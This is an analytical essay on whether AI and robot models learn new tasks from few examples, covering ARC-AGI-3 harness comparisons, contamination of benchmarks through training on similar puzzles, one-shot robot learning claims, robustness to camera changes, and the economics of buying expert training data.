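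The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two scores are for different sets of games, one public and one semi-private. The public games are easier. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's complaint. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses custom-made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that this might make comparisons between companies less equal, but thought that acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes results for both arrangements. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the Provider Adapter keeps the hidden reasoning and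 uses compaction.

The table gives Astra's scores and total costs on the semi-private games. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
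| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes the 99.9% score. Many reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7%. That is still about eight times Sol's score, so the harness can't explain all of Astra's improvement.

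With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the setting with no extra reasoning, so the table also doesn't support the idea that it succeeds only by computing more at each step. With the standard harness, more effort helped a great deal, presumably because the model had to reconstruct so much at every turn, but the highest setting also cost the least.

The adapter seems fairer than the standard harness for measuring how well a model learns a new task. It supplies no knowledge of the games. A person playing them remembers earlier levels without writing everything down, and a learner that loses its earlier observations has fewer additional examples to learn from. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and the foundation still thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with it.

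The two harnesses use the same weights and games, and differ mainly in how much experience the model retains. At the highest effort, Astra scored 36 points lower when it retained less. The drop should have been small if Astra had known the rules of these games from training. Some of it may come from lost plans rather than forgotten rules, but it suggests that Astra was using what it had found out while playing.

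### Fewer actions than people

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before launch, the foundation's researchers had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, even on games both could solve. ARC Prize now reports that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

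Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, says in a statement on OpenAI's launch page that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". This is correct by the test's measure, which excludes cost and prior data. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The prior data could have included a great deal of practice.

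### Practice on similar puzzles

Developers can now prepare for a secret test without seeing it. A model can generate new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, few puzzles in the secret test would be very different from all the generated ones. *ARC-AGI-3* states that the foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, deliberately or not.

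The foundation gives models the grids as numbers, without naming the test or explaining which number stands for which colour. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, which matches ARC's colour code. The model had therefore seen enough ARC material in training to recognize the format. This means that the rise from 3.0% to 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 can't be taken as a measure of better learning from a few examples, although it doesn't prove that Gemini had seen the hidden puzzles or show how many points the training on ARC material added.

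The third test is better protected. Only 25 games are public, and the designers made the private ones harder and deliberately different from them. But the format has been known since the preview in 2025, and a developer could build thousands of games with the same grid and controls and train a model on them. The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and wants to discount it, but it can't inspect a company's training data.

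There is some reason to suspect that training on similar games helped Opus 5. The foundation attributes the model's jump to 30.2% to stronger logical reasoning. But when Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, his private collection of interactive puzzle games, he found a much smaller improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this pattern is consistent with training on genre-specific data, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. A model that knows the rules before it acts isn't learning them from additional examples, even if it solves the puzzle in few actions.

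Astra's recorded games look more like learning. In its notes, it wrote down objects, rules and coordinates in its own shorthand. In a separate run, the foundation let it write and execute code. On a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find paths, then one for combat and another for the guards' patrols, and it checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. These records show that Astra built up a model of the game as it played, but they can't show whether it learned to do this from varied training or from thousands of similar games.

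Testing Astra and earlier models on games from another source, as Ning did with Opus 5, would help settle this. A much smaller gain on those games under the same harness would suggest that the original gain came from practice.

The ARC Prize Foundation calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalization but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", and Knoop has written that evidence for calling it AGI is lacking. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and no chance events, and the foundation acknowledges that they don't represent the real world's complexity.

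## Evidence from robots and deployed systems

Robots face the chance events that the ARC-AGI-3 games leave out. A robot opening a jar has to cope with slipping lids and with objects in new positions each time. CzechCrunch's *Vědci opustili skvělé kariéry a plní si miliardový sen* points out that robot movements have no equivalent of the internet, so the robot can't have learned this from a ready-made collection. Somebody has to record each demonstration, so a robot that needs fewer of them is valuable. Failure is also easy to see, because the jar stays closed.

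Outsiders can't easily repeat a robot trial because they need both the same robot and the same model. Most of the results so far come from the companies that developed the models.

### Familiar tasks in new homes

Homes, like hospitals, differ from one another. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence that controls two-armed robots on wheels. The model receives camera images and an instruction such as "clean the bedroom", writes down the next step ("pick up the pillow"), and then produces the movements for it. The researchers tested it on tasks such as putting dishes in the sink, in three real homes absent from the training data and in unfamiliar mock rooms where they could repeat trials under the same conditions.

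The training data included about 400 hours of these robots doing housework in about 100 homes. But 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, including stationary robot arms in other homes, laboratory robots, and captioned pictures from the web.

To measure the effect of variety, Black and colleagues trained models on the wheeled robots' data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations. Each model saw the same number of distinct samples, so those with more locations did not have more data. Average performance in the mock rooms generally rose with the number of locations. With 104, it was similar to that of a control model trained on data from the test rooms. This comparison, which Koh and colleagues also used, suggests that the shift to new rooms no longer reduced performance much.

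A model trained only on the wheeled robots' data from the 104 locations did significantly worse, as did one trained only on data from the test rooms. The location count excludes the homes where the fixed arms collected data, so even the model with three locations was trained on data from more than three homes.

Physical Intelligence's post *π0.5* (2025), which accompanies the paper, shows what each data source contributed when the robot had to move a named object to the right place. "Unfamiliar" categories are those absent from the robot data.

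| Training data | Success, familiar categories | Success, unfamiliar categories |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without web data | 82% | 74% |
| Without laboratory robots | 67% | 49% |
| Without fixed arms in other homes | 57% | 31% |

The full model did better with the unfamiliar objects, probably because they were easier to handle, so comparing the rows is safer than comparing the columns. Leaving out the web data lowered the score by 20 points on unfamiliar categories and by only one point on familiar ones. The robot had never handled objects from the unfamiliar categories, but the model had probably learned from the web what they look like. CLIP's success with drawings has a similar explanation.

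All these tests had *k* = 0, and the company says it was not trying to teach the model new skills. The model still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away.

Its successors have moved towards a wider range of skills. Physical Intelligence released π\*0.6 in November 2025, which uses reinforcement learning to improve from the robot's own experience. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents a later model as having "emergent capabilities". According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the company reports that a single π0.7 model matches specialized versions of π\*0.6 at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. Replacing several models with one is an advance in breadth. But the company had already trained specialized models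 for these tasks, so they don't test whether π0.7 can learn a task that nobody had prepared for.

### One demonstration of a new task

The company Generalist AI claims to have taken that step with GEN-1.5, announced in August 2026. A person takes 3 to 12 seconds to perform a task once with a pair of hand-held grippers. The recording of images and movements goes into the model's 30-second memory, and the robot then attempts the task with the objects in new positions. The weights don't change, so this is in-context learning with *k* = 1.

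Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59% over ten short tasks, such as undoing a zipper, opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. Brief fine-tuning on about 50 demonstrations per task raised the average to 83%. The table also includes the company's previous model, GEN-1, as described by Robotics and Automation News (2026).

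| Model | Additional examples per task | Change of weights | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-1.5 | One demonstration, 3–12 seconds | None | 59% on ten tasks |
| GEN-1.5 | About 50 demonstrations, 5 minutes | Ten gradient steps | 83% on ten tasks |
| GEN-1 | About 1 hour of robot data | Fine-tuning | 99% on certain tasks |

The table suggests that a robot can now reach a usable starting point very quickly but still needs more data to become reliable. The rows do not form an adaptation curve, because the learning method changes from row to row and GEN-1's tasks may have differed from the others.

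The novelty of the tasks is harder to establish. Generalist AI says that it did not engineer them into the pretraining data and that it prompts the model without regard to what those data contain, which is a weaker claim than saying the tasks were absent. According to Xataka's *Hasta ahora había que entrenar a un robot para cada tarea nueva*, the company has pretrained its models on more than half a million hours of physical interaction. CzechCrunch reports that the company collected the data by sending recording devices to thousands of people, who wore them at home while folding boxes or opening bags of crisps. The recordings therefore probably include someone opening a jar.

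Generalist AI describes this kind of adaptation as "closer to reminding the model of something it nearly knows". *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li, 2026) makes a similar point: a few seconds of demonstration can't teach a robot to grasp from scratch, only what to do now. Generalist AI adds that the ten gradient steps changed the weights by less than 0.15%, and suggests that they slightly rearranged existing knowledge. This is weak evidence, since a small change in the weights can have a large effect on behaviour. The size of the prior data is stronger evidence, since half a million hours is about 86 years of experience at 16 waking hours a day.

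Generalist AI does not report a control run with no demonstration. There are few sensible things to do with a closed jar, so a well-trained model might open it anyway. If success had averaged 40% without a demonstration, the demonstration would account for only 19 of the 59 percentage points. Generalist AI also does not report a control in which the robot is shown a different action with the same objects, such as turning the jar upside down, to test whether it does that instead.

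Some of Generalist AI's other results are harder to attribute to memory. The pretraining data contain no simulations, but for some tasks the company could record a demonstration in a simulator and use it to prompt the real robot. The robot then handled objects of different sizes in different places. The model must have matched something more abstract than the scene's appearance, though it may still have learned the task during pretraining. The company gives no success rate for these trials. DARPA's TIAMAT programme also concerns transfer from simple simulations to the real world. To show how much a simulation helps, an experimenter would have to compare success on the same real task after simulated experience, after an equal amount of real experience, and after neither.

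In another case, the company fine-tuned GEN-1.5 on five minutes of people sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. The robot swept with a banana when given one instead of the brush, and when given a dustpan, it used it to lift the block and tip it into the bowl. The company searched descriptions of about 1.9 million scenes in its pretraining data and says that even the closest ones bore little resemblance to this. Few developers disclose that much about their prior data, but the company doesn't say how often the robot succeeded.

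Such improvisation became stronger with fewer fine-tuning steps. The company presumes that a lightly adapted model stays closer to what it learned in pretraining and so has more behaviours to draw on. If so, the version most reliable at the demonstrated task may not cope best when something changes, and choosing a version by its success rate under the demonstrated conditions could mean choosing one that adapts less well.

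Nobody outside Generalist appears to have tested GEN-1.5 on tasks they chose themselves. Humanoid Guide's *Generalist unveils GEN-1.5 for one shot physical learning* notes that the announcement offered no independent validation. Xataka reports that *Wired* saw the robots at work and noted that they were inconsistent, and that the company confirmed this. An independent test would let visitors bring objects and tasks that the company had not seen.

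Other groups report related results, which makes the claim more plausible. Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a "GPT Moment" for Robotics*, lists work by Skild, Rhoda and Ant Group, and an academic project in which Edward Johns and his team taught a robot a thousand tasks in a day from one demonstration each. That project relied partly on breaking tasks into subtasks, so its designers supplied some of the structure. Paxton also thinks that in-context learning usually doesn't arise by itself in robotics, and that developers often have to train for it. Generalist AI says it did not. The company tentatively suggests that the ability arose because physical work is full of repeated cycles, so a model that learns to predict the next box being folded may also be learning how to continue from an example.

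Additional examples can also come from videos of people. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5* reports that a model for humanoid robots succeeded 15% of the time with objects new to it, and 55% after further training that included videos of people handling those objects. A control trained on the same amount of video of other objects would show how much of the 40-point gain came from seeing the test objects themselves.

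### Moving the camera

Simulated tests let researchers change one thing at a time. LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. LIBERO-Plus repeats such tasks with changes such as a different camera angle, background, lighting or level of image noise. A person doing the task would hardly notice most of these changes.

*How Representational Priors Shape Generalization in World Action Models* (Chun, Jeong and Kim, 2026) reports how well nine robot controllers performed after training on the original LIBERO scenes. Each was built on a model that generates or edits images or video. The table shows three of them, including one whose image model started from random weights.

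| Underlying model | Camera | Background | Light | Image noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2, a video generator | 16.4% | 53.7% | 78.2% | 37.7% |
| FLUX.2, an image editor | 77.6% | 84.9% | 98.5% | 94.9% |
| FLUX.2 with random starting weights | 65.3% | 56.8% | 71.4% | 62.0% |

The controller built on Wan2.2 succeeded in 78.2% of trials with altered lighting, so it had evidently learned the tasks, but it succeeded in 16.4% of trials with a moved camera. If the two sets of trials were otherwise about equally difficult, and new lighting doesn't make a task easier, moving the camera lowered its success rate by at least about 62 percentage points. A plausible reason is that moving the camera changes where everything appears in the image, while new lighting mostly changes colours and brightness.

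The robot data were the same in every row, so the differences come from the underlying model. Pretraining raised FLUX.2's average from 63.9% to 89.0%. It may help because an image editor learns from many pairs of pictures that differ in background or lighting. But FLUX.2 without pretraining beat the pretrained Wan2.2, so the model's design also matters.

Chun and colleagues looked for a property that would predict this before any robot training. They recorded a model's internal activity for 40 unaltered scenes, which gives a set of directions in which ordinary scenes differ from one another. They then altered each picture and measured the resulting change in activity, *d*. Their score is

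1 − |P*d*|²/|*d*|²

where P*d* is the part of *d* that lies along the ordinary directions. A score near 1 means that a moved camera or a new lamp changes the activity in ways that don't resemble a change of scene, so the controller can more easily learn to ignore it. The average score was 0.594 for Wan2.2 and 0.799 for FLUX.2. Across all nine models, the correlation between average score and average success is about 0.91, or 0.79 without Wan2.2. Nine models are few, but the idea is useful because it would let a developer reject a poor starting model before paying for robot training.

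These changes do not alter the correct movements, so failure at *k* = 0 is a defect in the learner. Chun and colleagues deliberately excluded changes to the instruction or the task.

### Entering a new city

Self-driving cars have faced natural shifts for years, since every city has its own roads, signs and driving habits. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel compares a teenager's 20 hours of practice with the data that Waymo and Tesla have needed, but this comparison is about learning to drive at all. To assess learning from few examples, it is more informative to measure how much local data a system needs in its next city. A person who learned in one city can usually drive in another on the first day.

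For a self-driving car company, the comparable measure would be how far its cars drive in a city before they carry passengers without a human driver, together with their safety record afterward. If remote staff can help cars that are stuck, the record should also include how often they do. A list of cities where a service operates doesn't show this, because a company might collect a great deal of local data first or open only in the districts with the easiest streets. A delayed launch is also ambiguous, because the company may be waiting for a permit.

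Suppose a company needed a million miles of local driving before opening in its second city but only 10,000 in its tenth, with the same accident rate. This would be real progress in adaptation, but the learning method may have improved, or data from the first nine cities may have left little new to learn in the tenth. The company could separate these causes by training its old method on the newer data and testing it in the tenth city. It could also test in a city that differs sharply from the others, such as one with heavy snow or traffic on the other side of the road.

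### Buying examples from experts

Patel's broader argument is that if models could pick up a new skill from a few examples, AI developers would not need to buy so many. Data suppliers such as Mercor and Surge, which earn billions of dollars a year, recruit specialists to produce examples of particular kinds of work. He describes job listings for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and management consultants to write up market research. By his account, each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers, explain their reasoning and draw up grading criteria.

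Reinforcement learning doesn't remove the need for experts' examples, he explains, because a model must already solve a problem occasionally, and the examples get it to that point. After that, the model may still make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

However, buying data may be cheaper than finding a better way to learn. If a developer spends $20 million on examples of one skill, and customers then use that skill a billion times, the data cost two cents per use. A method that needed a tenth of the examples would save at most $18 million, and the research to find it might fail. Patel himself says that developers can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions, so even very inefficient learning is profitable.

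Developers might also buy many examples even if a model learns quickly at first. If error falls as n^(−0.25), halving it takes 16 times as many examples. A model might do a task tolerably after 50 examples, and a developer might still buy thousands because customers won't pay for tolerable work. The purchases would then reflect the cost of the last improvements and give little evidence of how much the model learned from the first 50 examples.

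Total spending is the number of skills multiplied by the number of examples per skill and the price per example. If spending doubles, developers may be teaching twice as many skills with no change in how well models learn. The price per example may also rise because the remaining tasks require more expensive experts. Some of the money pays for grading criteria and practice environments, which are not examples in the same sense. Spending is therefore evidence that developers find expert data worth buying, but it doesn't measure how few examples would have been enough.

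More detailed records could show whether adaptation is improving. A developer could choose new skills before training and publish how many examples each successive model needed to reach the same score on them. If that number fell from one model to the next, it would be evidence of improvement, even if total spending rose. A developer could also withhold purchased data for a few randomly chosen skills and compare the model's results on those skills with its results on the rest. If it did nearly as well without the data, it would be generalizing from the skills it had been taught.

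Patel also infers that data drive progress from how quickly open models catch up. He cites an estimate from the research group Epoch that they lag the best closed models by only four months. He argues that competitors can copy data by collecting a model's answers through its public interface, but can't copy training tricks that way. However, a model's answers reflect everything that made it good, including any better training method. A competitor who trains on those answers can benefit from the method without knowing what it was, so the short lag doesn't show whether data or training methods mattered more.

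Sales of AI services also don't show whether a model can generalize broadly from a few examples, because developers can train it in advance on many common office tasks. Patel takes the growth in AI companies' revenue as a sign that such training is very valuable even without human-like sample efficiency. He thinks other jobs, including software engineering, regularly involve problems far from anything in the training data. To test whether a deployed model can handle such problems, an employer would have to record them as they came up, give the model the same few examples a new employee would get, and compare the model's results with the employee's.
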